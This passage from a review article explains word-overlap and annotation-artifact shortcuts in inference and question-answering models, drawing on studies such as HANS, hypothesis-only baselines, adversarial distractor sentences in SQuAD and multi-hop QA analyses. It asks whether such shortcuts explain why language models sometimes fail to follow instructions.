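# Word-overlap shortcuts in language-understanding models, and whether they explain failures to follow instructions

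## Inference tasks, shortcuts and instructions: what the terms mean

A word-overlap shortcut is a rule that a language-understanding model can learn in training, which is to treat two texts as agreeing if they share their words. Such texts usually do agree, so models that use the rule score well on ordinary tests. The rule fails when the same words, in another order, mean something else. Researchers have documented such rules since 2017, at first in models that judged inferences or answered questions about a passage. Later work turned to large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chat assistants. People give these systems instructions in ordinary language, and the systems sometimes do something else. One proposed explanation is that a familiar cue in the prompt triggers a familiar response, much as shared words triggered a "yes" in the older models. Judging that explanation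 requires fairly exact terms, most of which come from work on two tasks.

### Two tests of understanding

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a first sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). "Non-entailment" covers the last two. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built SNLI, a collection of 570,152 such pairs, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed paid online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. The standard for entailment is looser than logical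 proof, because a hypothesis follows if a person who reads the premise would normally conclude that it is true.

Bowman and colleagues chose the task because entailment and contradiction are part of meaning at every level, from single words to whole texts. A system that judges them correctly across many kinds of sentences would seem to need some representation of what the sentences mean. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) later introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Much of the research on overlap shortcuts uses models trained on MNLI.

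In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must answer by marking a stretch of the passage. The best-known collection is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" gives a cause, not a place. Rajpurkar and colleagues clearly saw word matching as a risk, since they asked workers to put questions in their own words and disabled copying from the passage. A simple baseline that looked for matching words scored 20% on F1, a measure of agreement with the correct answer, compared with 51.0% for their best model and 86.8% for people.

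Both tests assume that a machine that does well must have understanding, because a person would need it to do well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, warn against inferring a human-like strategy from human-like performance. They cite an animal experiment in which rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were in fact smelling the paint.

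### Measuring word overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. With h for the hypothesis and p for the premise, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, write it as

|h ∩ p| / |h|

The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", since the money went to the doctor. Yet all five words of the hypothesis, counting "the" twice, occur in the premise, so the overlap is 5/5 = 1.0. The hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" does follow from the premise. It has the same five words, and the formula ignores word order, so its overlap is also 1.0. A rule that uses only overlap must therefore give both hypotheses the same answer and get one of them wrong.

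McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test around pairs like this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They label the false one "non-entailment" and leave open whether it is a contradiction. The doctor might also have paid the actor, although most readers would take the premise to rule that out.

Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on MNLI and then sorted SNLI pairs by overlap.

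| Overlap | Entailment pairs judged correctly | Non-entailment pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 to just under 1.0 | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| above 0 and under 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% |

BERT is strongly biased towards "entailment" only when every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. A single word that isn't in the premise is often enough to weaken this bias. When the two share few words, BERT makes the opposite error and rejects many valid inferences that use new words. The 13.3% figure may make the model look somewhat worse than it is, because SNLI contains labelling mistakes, which affect small groups such as this one most.

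### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. A shortcut, or heuristic, is a decision rule that relies on a surface cue, works on most training examples and fails when the cue suggests a different answer from the meaning. A spurious correlation in the data does not always produce a shortcut in the trained model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched MNLI for surface patterns that predict a label and then checked whether models used them. In one pattern, the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". This pattern was very strongly linked to a label, with an odds ratio of about 10, but neither BERT nor its successor RoBERTa relied on it. Of the ten patterns taken from the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

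An ordinary test cannot expose a shortcut, because researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test parts, and both parts have the same regularities. An out-of-distribution test uses data in which those regularities need not hold. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the ordinary case as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the inputs and Y the answers. Out of distribution, the two differ. In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons on images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. When the shapes changed places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape.

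The term "shortcut" has no single formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature with no causal tie to the label, and a feature that small adversarial changes can break. The definition above is closest to the first.

"Not part of the task" is harder to define. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single feature in a language-understanding task should be informative about the answer on its own, so every simple correlation is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews, since the word can also be negated or used sarcastically. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that nearly every word in real text will correlate with some label, often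 harmlessly. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. Recognizing this difference between the two words requires knowledge of the task, because statistics on the data can't reveal it.

Overlap is an awkward case under either view. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that overlap is relevant to entailment, unlike a director's name, which is irrelevant to the quality of a film. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from the premise above, but "The teacher paid the doctor", which differs by one word, does not. In their terms, overlap is often necessary for entailment but not sufficient. A good model should therefore be sensitive to overlap,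 and it goes wrong only when it treats overlap as sufficient.

### Why training leaves the rule in place

Standard training picks the model f with the lowest average error over the n training examples, that is, the lowest value of

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer to input xᵢ is, given the correct answer yᵢ. Every example has the same weight, so, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) notes, large groups of examples dominate the result and small groups can do badly without much effect on it.

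McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and non-entailment in 261, so the rule "full overlap means entailment" is right about 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions make up about 0.06% of the corpus, so a model that gets them all wrong loses almost no average accuracy. A model could also keep the rule and get 133 of the exceptions right by learning a second shortcut about negation, because those pairs have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care").

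A model that had learned who did what to whom, however, would also get the exceptions right, and its average error would be even lower. Training does not produce such a model, partly because some features are easier to extract than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network, and reports that networks can rely on a more available feature at the expense of a more predictive one.

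*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that an extreme case of shortcut learning can occur in a simple linear classifier. One input always equals the label. A second input, the cue, agrees with the label in only a fraction ρ of cases but is larger by a factor B, and the remaining inputs are noise. Standard training can still produce a classifier that relies more on the cue than on the perfect feature (Bw_z > w_y, where w_z and w_y are the learned weights on the cue and the perfect feature). This happens because training converges on the classifier that separates the training examples with the smallest weights. A large input needs only a small weight, and the classifier can use the noise to memorise the examples where the cue is wrong. Language models are not linear classifiers, so the theorem shows only a possible mechanism for them,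 but it does show that a perfectly reliable feature in the data does not always prevent a shortcut.

### From pretraining to instructions

BERT is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains on labelled examples of one task. Rajaee and colleagues investigated which stage produces the overlap rule, using HANS pairs, all with full overlap. Before fine-tuning, BERT judged 57.5% of the entailment pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailment pairs correctly, which is close to guessing and shows little lean toward either answer. After fine-tuning on 16 samples, the figures were 73.2% and 34.4%, and with 512, the largest number tested, they were 100% and 0.1%. In this experiment at least, the rule came from the fine-tuning examples, not from pretraining.

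A chat assistant is trained in more stages. Pretraining, usually on predicting the next word, produces a model that continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people or another model compare several responses to the same prompt, and the training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. These stages produce instruction following, which means doing what the instruction in the prompt says, including its constraints on form and content.

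The examples used in the later stages of training have their own regularities. If the correct response to nearly every training prompt that contains a question is to answer it, a model could learn to answer questions regardless of the rest of the prompt. When asked to translate "What causes precipitation to fall?" into French, it would reply "gravity" instead of translating the question.

### Three conditions for a shortcut failure

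A wrong response on its own does not reveal its cause. The working test for what follows has three conditions:

1. The cue predicts the response in the training data.
2. Changing the cue while keeping the meaning changes the response.
3. Changing the meaning while keeping the cue does not change the response.

In the doctor and actor example, the MNLI counts show the link between overlap and "entailment" in the training data. Rewriting "The actor paid the doctor" as "The performer gave the physician money" changes only the cue. The hypothesis still follows, but its overlap drops to 2/6, so a model that relies on overlap should move away from "entailment". Swapping the two nouns in the original hypothesis changes only the meaning. The overlap stays at 1.0, so the same model should still answer "entailment".

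A correlation between a word pattern and a label in the data is only weak evidence that a model relies on the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns that strongly predicted the verdict in film reviews, and rewriting them with the sentiment intact did not change BERT's predictions in any of the 13 cases. A model can also fail the noun swap for reasons unrelated to overlap, such as being unable to handle the passive. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailment pairs in MNLI, where the grammar is more familiar, so some of the HANS failures may be due to unfamiliar grammar. Rewording can also make an example harder, since "physician" may be a harder word than "doctor", and an edit meant to preserve the meaning sometimes changes it. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model write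 such edits, and of 100 accepted edits that were checked, 94 kept the correct label.

The same test applies to instructions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers that take a camera image and a written instruction. In training, each of the two tasks was always filmed from its own viewpoint. At test time, they paired the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. Their shortcut rate counts only trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the viewpoint, not other failures. Some controllers followed the viewpoint, while others trained on the same data never did.

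Gerigk and colleagues could build the link between cue and task into the training set. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial language models, so they have to infer that link from the model's behaviour or from similar public data.

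## 2017–2018: inference labels that can be guessed from single words

Word overlap depends on both sentences of a pair, but in 2018 several groups found a cruder problem in SNLI and MultiNLI, where the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. This is probably because paid workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label, and many seem to have settled on quick ways of doing it. About 2,500 workers wrote hypotheses for SNLI and 387 for MultiNLI.

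*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. In one SNLI premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out the details. The neutral one adds a purpose, that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family". The false one contains "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

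The same habits recur across the corpus. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are more common in true hypotheses, and additions such as "tall" or "because" are more common in neutral ones. False hypotheses often contain "nobody" or "never". They also often contain "sleeping", because a sleeping person can't be doing most of what people do in photos. "Cat" is also a sign of a false hypothesis, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample true hypothesis contained both "animals" and "outdoors".

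Hypothesis length is another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers apparently wrote some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The writing task therefore probably helped create the overlap cue as well.

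### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested on the hypotheses without their premises. If the label depended on both sentences, this classifier should do little better than always giving the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) adapted InferSent, a neural network that processes the words in order and condenses the sentence into a list of numbers, which a small classifier uses to pick the label.

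| Dataset | Most common label | fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | InferSent (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres in the training set | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The network does only slightly better than fastText, which suggests that most of the usable signal is in single words and short phrases. MultiNLI labels are harder to guess from such cues than SNLI labels, perhaps because MultiNLI covers more genres. Williams and colleagues had already noticed that 48% of the MultiNLI development pairs containing a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. Negation is therefore a useful hint, but a model that answered "contradiction" at every negation would still be wrong on more than half of these pairs.

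Poliak and colleagues tested eight other datasets, and their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. Some of these results have causes other than workers' stock phrases. One dataset has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which a classifier can judge from what it has learned about experts. In another, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements often produced bad grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly called non-entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly called entailed.

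Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes an experiment in which three large language models rewrote part of SNLI. BERT classifiers given only the new hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy. The comparison with the original is not quite fair, because three models probably write in fewer ways than 2,500 people, but the models did use many of the same strategies as the workers.

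### Finding the telltale words

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

Suppose, with invented counts, that a corpus has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label. "Nobody" occurs in 60 of them, of which 54 are contradictions, 3 are entailed and 3 are neutral. Then p(word, class) is 54/3,000 = 0.018, p(word) is 60/3,000 = 0.02 and p(class) is 1/3. The ratio is 0.018 / (0.02 × 1/3) = 2.7, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is about 0.99. A PMI of zero would mean the word carries no information about the label.

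Rare words distort this measure. If "trombone" occurs three times in the same invented corpus, always in a contradiction, its ratio is 3.0 and it ranks above "nobody", although it could help label only three sentences. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. In the example, "nobody" now has 154 contradictions out of 360, a ratio of 1.28, while "trombone" has 103 out of 303, a ratio of 1.02.

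Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label. In SNLI, this share was 1.00 for "Nobody" with contradiction, 0.93 for "tall" with neutral, and 0.90 for "instrument" with entailment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) extends the analysis to two-word phrases and finds that "going to" and "waiting for" predict neutral. Even the most predictive of these words are fairly rare, so a hypothesis-only classifier needs many of them to reach 67% accuracy.

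### Appended phrases and swapped words

These counts describe the datasets. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) altered test pairs to see what models do when they have both sentences. They had read 100 errors by a strong MultiNLI model and attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation words. Each of their "stress tests" targets one such weakness. Several add an always-true statement to one of the two sentences, which leaves the correct label unchanged. When the hypothesis ended in "and true is true", people still gave the expected label 91% of the time.

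| Change to the MultiNLI development pairs | Accuracy range of six models |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5–74.2% |
| "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3% |
| "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4% |
| "and true is true" five times after the premise | 48.0–63.7% |
| A sentence paired with a copy in which an antonym replaces one word | 6.3–36.4% |

The kinds of error are more informative than the drops in accuracy. "And true is true" adds words that the premise usually lacks, lowering the overlap, and the models answered "neutral" too often. Wrong "neutral" answers rose from 34.7% of InferSent's errors to 86.3%. In the antonym test, overlap is high ("I love the Cinderella story", "I hate the Cinderella story"), and on average 86.4% of the errors were wrong "entailment" answers. Both results are consistent with models relying on word overlap.

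In the negation test, the additional errors were again "neutral" answers. If "not" had pushed the models towards "contradiction", wrong "contradiction" answers should have increased, but they did not. Naik and colleagues therefore suspected that the extra words mattered more than the negation.

Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network on examples ending in "and false is not true", and its accuracy on the test with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. It scored only 49.0% when the added phrase was "green is not red", so it had learned to ignore just the one phrase it was trained on.

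*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) built sentence pairs by taking premises from SNLI's training set and replacing one word or short phrase in each. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". Under SNLI's rules, both sentences describe the same event, so this pair is a contradiction. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI itself.

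Models trained on SNLI did much worse on the new test. Decomposable Attention fell from 84.7% on the ordinary test to 51.9%, and ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, where the answer is "entailment", but only 3.3% of the pairs that swapped one planet for another. Its accuracy depended heavily on how often the two words had appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training. It scored 40.2% on pairs that never had and 98.5% on pairs that had at least 100 times.

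ESIM seems to have treated near-identical sentences as entailment unless it had learned that the two differing words exclude each other, so its failures came from both a bias towards overlap and a lack of word knowledge. The accuracy of a version with access to WordNet, a database of word relations, dropped only from 88.6% to 83.5%. Most of the problem disappeared when the model had the missing facts, even though the overlap in the test pairs was just as high.

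### Argument comprehension and the word "not"

A similar problem appeared in a test of reasoning about arguments. For *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) built 1,970 items from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to a conclusion. One warrant supports the claim and the other its opposite. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

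People averaged 79.8% on a sample of these items, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. BERT's best run reached 77.0%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that a model with so little relevant knowledge could score this high by reasoning. They found that in 64% of the items only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that this warrant was correct in 61% of those items. When they trained BERT on the warrants without the claims or reasons, its best run still reached 71.2%.

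They then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct in one version and incorrect in the other, so a model that looks only at the warrants must score 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50.4%, with a best run of 53.3%.

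The word "not" cannot explain all of BERT's 77% score, because the warrant containing it was correct only 52% of the time in the test portion. BERT had probably combined many words from the warrants, and mirroring the items balances all of them. A model that understood the arguments but overlooked the negation in the claim would also score 50%, though the 71.2% from warrants alone makes a shortcut the better explanation. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair conclusion about a model fine-tuned on 1,210 examples of this task, but it does not show what BERT could learn from better data.

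### Can ignore the premise, or does ignore it?

Gururangan and colleagues split the inference test sets into "Easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "Hard" pairs, which it had not. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. They took the gap as a sign that these models, too, rely heavily on artifacts.

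The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The Hard pairs are the ones fastText misclassified, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using the premise much of the time. The Hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, since a contradiction without a word like "nobody" or "sleeping" is probably subtler.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a hypothesis-only classifier is a different model from one trained on both sentences. Its score measures how well the hypothesis alone predicts the labels in a dataset, but does not show whether a model that sees both sentences ignores the premise.

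Testing a fully trained model without the premise is also inconclusive. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT and RoBERTa score about 35% on MultiNLI when the premise is removed, the same as always giving the most common label. This could mean that they don't use cues in the hypothesis, or that they respond oddly to inputs unlike their training data. The same doubt applies to *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Without the premises, two large language models had F1 scores of 21–29% on it, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. A low score can't rule out cues that a model could learn from a dataset's hypotheses unless the model has first trained on them.

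A more direct test keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose SNLI pairs whose labels a simpler model had guessed, in most cases probably with the help of artifacts, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the labels changed. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false under the original premise, where she was in a green field, and true under the new one, where she was in the Sahara. The hypothesis stayed the same, so a model that relied on cues in it should have kept its old answer.

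RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, mostly changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy was 90% on contradictions turned into entailments and 76–78% on four of the other five kinds of change, but only 42% on the fifth, neutral pairs turned into entailments. These figures are rough because there were only 50 pairs of each kind, but the 42% is consistent with some reliance on cues for "neutral". A classifier that used only words and short phrases from both sentences scored 16% overall, so simple word matching can't explain RoBERTa's success.

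Elazar and colleagues automatically replaced each hypothesis's premise with one from another random pair, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer. They then counted how often models changed an earlier answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". Across ten datasets, how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the data. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, became less sensitive to the swapped part as its prompt included more examples, even though its ordinary accuracy improved.

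Random swaps can miss a model's reliance on word overlap, however. A random premise usually shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that answers "neutral" whenever overlap is low would pass the test without understanding either sentence. Hypothesis-only baselines can't detect overlap, because they use only one of the two sentences. A dataset could therefore have a hypothesis-only score no better than guessing and still teach a model that shared words mean "entailment".

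## 2017–2021: answering questions by matching words

In question answering, the relevant overlap is between the question and the passage. In SQuAD, the sentence that contains the answer often repeats much of the question. A system can therefore answer many questions by finding the sentence most like the question and taking a phrase of the right kind from it.

### The right type of phrase near the right words

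Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe this rule as choosing an answer that is of the type the question asks for, such as a time for "when", and is close to important words from the question. One of their examples is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions building activity in one sentence, then lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates. Fully understanding the passage requires connecting the two sentences, but the rule only requires finding the dates next to the church's name.

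They used the rule as a guide in designing FastQA, a fairly simple neural network. Its input marks each word in the passage that also occurs in the question. A basic version scored 58.2 F1 without markers and 71.8 with a plain yes-or-no marker. The full system scored 77.1 on the official test, close to the best rival's 77.9, although it lacked the elaborate word-by-word comparison of question and passage that most rivals used.

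Weissenborn and colleagues then checked some of FastQA's answers by hand. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that FastQA relied on the rule, because a system that understood the passage would also give the rule's answer whenever that answer was correct. One question FastQA got wrong asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage gives the dates of both the record high and the record low in a single sentence, so finding a date near "Fresno" and "temperature" isn't enough to answer correctly.

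### Adding a sentence that almost answers the question

A more direct test is to give the system a second sentence that matches the question but doesn't answer it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ran this test on sixteen published systems. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

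1. A program changes the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the correct one from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
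4. Paid workers correct the grammar, and others reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. An approved sentence then goes at the end of the passage.

The correct answer doesn't change, because the new sentence is about another company and another market. Another question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A version of BiDAF, one of the leading systems of the time, correctly answered "John Elway". It switched to "Jeff Dean" when the passage also said that a quarterback of that name "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

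Each question had up to five approved sentences. AddSent tried them all and kept the one that produced the worst answer, while a variant called AddOneSent picked one at random.

| Passage | Average F1 of the sixteen systems | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With a random approved sentence | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With the most damaging approved sentence | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The last row overstates how easily people are distracted, because it takes the worst result from up to five groups of workers, and one group may well make a mistake for an unrelated reason. When the sentence was picked at random, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost 28.8.

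Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the systems had answered correctly before the false sentence was added. When these systems then went wrong, they took their answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3%, so most of their mistakes had little to do with the false sentence.

The systems' successes also suggest word matching. Of the questions that a version of BiDAF still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions, where changing a single word removes much of the overlap between the question and the false sentence. We would expect both results if the system chose between two sentences by how well each matched the question.

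Things other than word overlap can also mislead these systems. In another attack, a program searched for ten-word strings of gibberish that would lower scores the most, and the average F1 of four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7. Even when the program used only common English words, without drawing on the question, the average fell to 46.1. But the gibberish did much less harm to systems other than the one it was made for. Strings that reduced BiDAF's F1 to 4.8 left another system, Match-LSTM, at 58.4. AddSent's sentences, however, worked well across systems, which suggests the systems shared a weakness.

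Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, and its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they then used different false answers and moved the false sentence to the start of the passage, the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers, much as Naik and colleagues' network had learned to ignore one particular phrase.

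### Questions reduced to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, left the passage alone and removed words from the question. They defined the importance of a word xᵢ as the amount of confidence the model loses without it:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here x is the question, x₋ᵢ is the question without that word, and f is the probability the model gives to its original answer y. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates importance, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same.

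In one SQuAD passage, Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91. On average, SQuAD questions could be cut to 2.27 words before the answer changed. People had an F1 score of 80.6 with the full questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones. Asked to choose between a reduced question and one with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly.

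In another case, the passage says where both the Panthers and the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl. The question is about the Broncos, and the procedure removed "Broncos" first. The remaining words didn't identify the team, but the model's confidence stayed about the same.

A model's confidence in an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the question supports it. Every question in this version of SQuAD has an answer in the passage, so training gives the model no reason to become less certain when a question makes no sense. Feng and colleagues tried to supply one by training the model further to maximise

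Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers to ordinary questions. The second rewards uncertainty on the reduced questions x̃, since the entropy H is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. λ sets the balance between the two. After this training, the average reduced question had 4.97 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%, so the model's earlier confidence on reduced questions was not necessary for its accuracy.

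These results are weaker evidence of how the model handles a complete question. "Did" is unlike any question in the training data, and the procedure is designed to find the shortest fragment that preserves the answer. As with inference models tested without a premise, odd behaviour on an incomplete input doesn't prove that the model ignores the missing part when it is there. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a better test, because the question would still be normal and its answer would change.

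### Two-step questions with one-step answers

HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 "multi-hop" questions, aims to make matching harder by requiring the reader to use several sentences rather than one. In its standard form, each question comes with ten paragraphs. Two contain the facts the reader is supposed to combine, and eight are distractors.

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a reserve in the Congo protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that its former name was "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the name there and ignore the reserve.

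Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that processes each paragraph separately and takes its answer from the one that seems most likely to contain it. This model cannot combine facts from two paragraphs, yet it scored 67.1 on F1, when the best competing system had 69.8. They also sorted 100 questions of the bonobo type by hand:

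- 27 really did require both paragraphs.
- 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, usually offering only one candidate of the right type.
- 26 contained more information than a reader needed to find the answer.
- 8 were simple one-step questions.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The useful cue in the bonobo example is the type of answer, but in an example from *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019), it is word overlap. The question asks which city has the head office of a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family. A reader should first identify the family's company as the Oberoi Group. However, the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" repeats most of the question.

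Chen and Durrett trained a model to score each sentence separately and pick the one containing the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice, and on 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, a similar collection with multiple-choice answers. Finding the sentence is easier than finding the answer, so these figures somewhat overstate how many questions have a one-step solution. On WikiHop, a model that saw only the question and the answer choices got 59.7% right, while three published systems that also used the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. Inference datasets had much the same problem, since a classifier could guess their labels without the premise.

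Harder distractors helped only partly. When Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that their single-paragraph model rated especially likely to contain the answer, the model's score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it with distractors chosen the same way, its score recovered to 60.1. The model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so many questions must have remained answerable from just one.

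### Why models learn the shortcut first

These studies show that shortcuts work on many questions, but they don't explain why a model would prefer shortcuts when the training data also contains questions on which they fail. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated this by making two versions of the same SQuAD items, one with a shortcut and one without.

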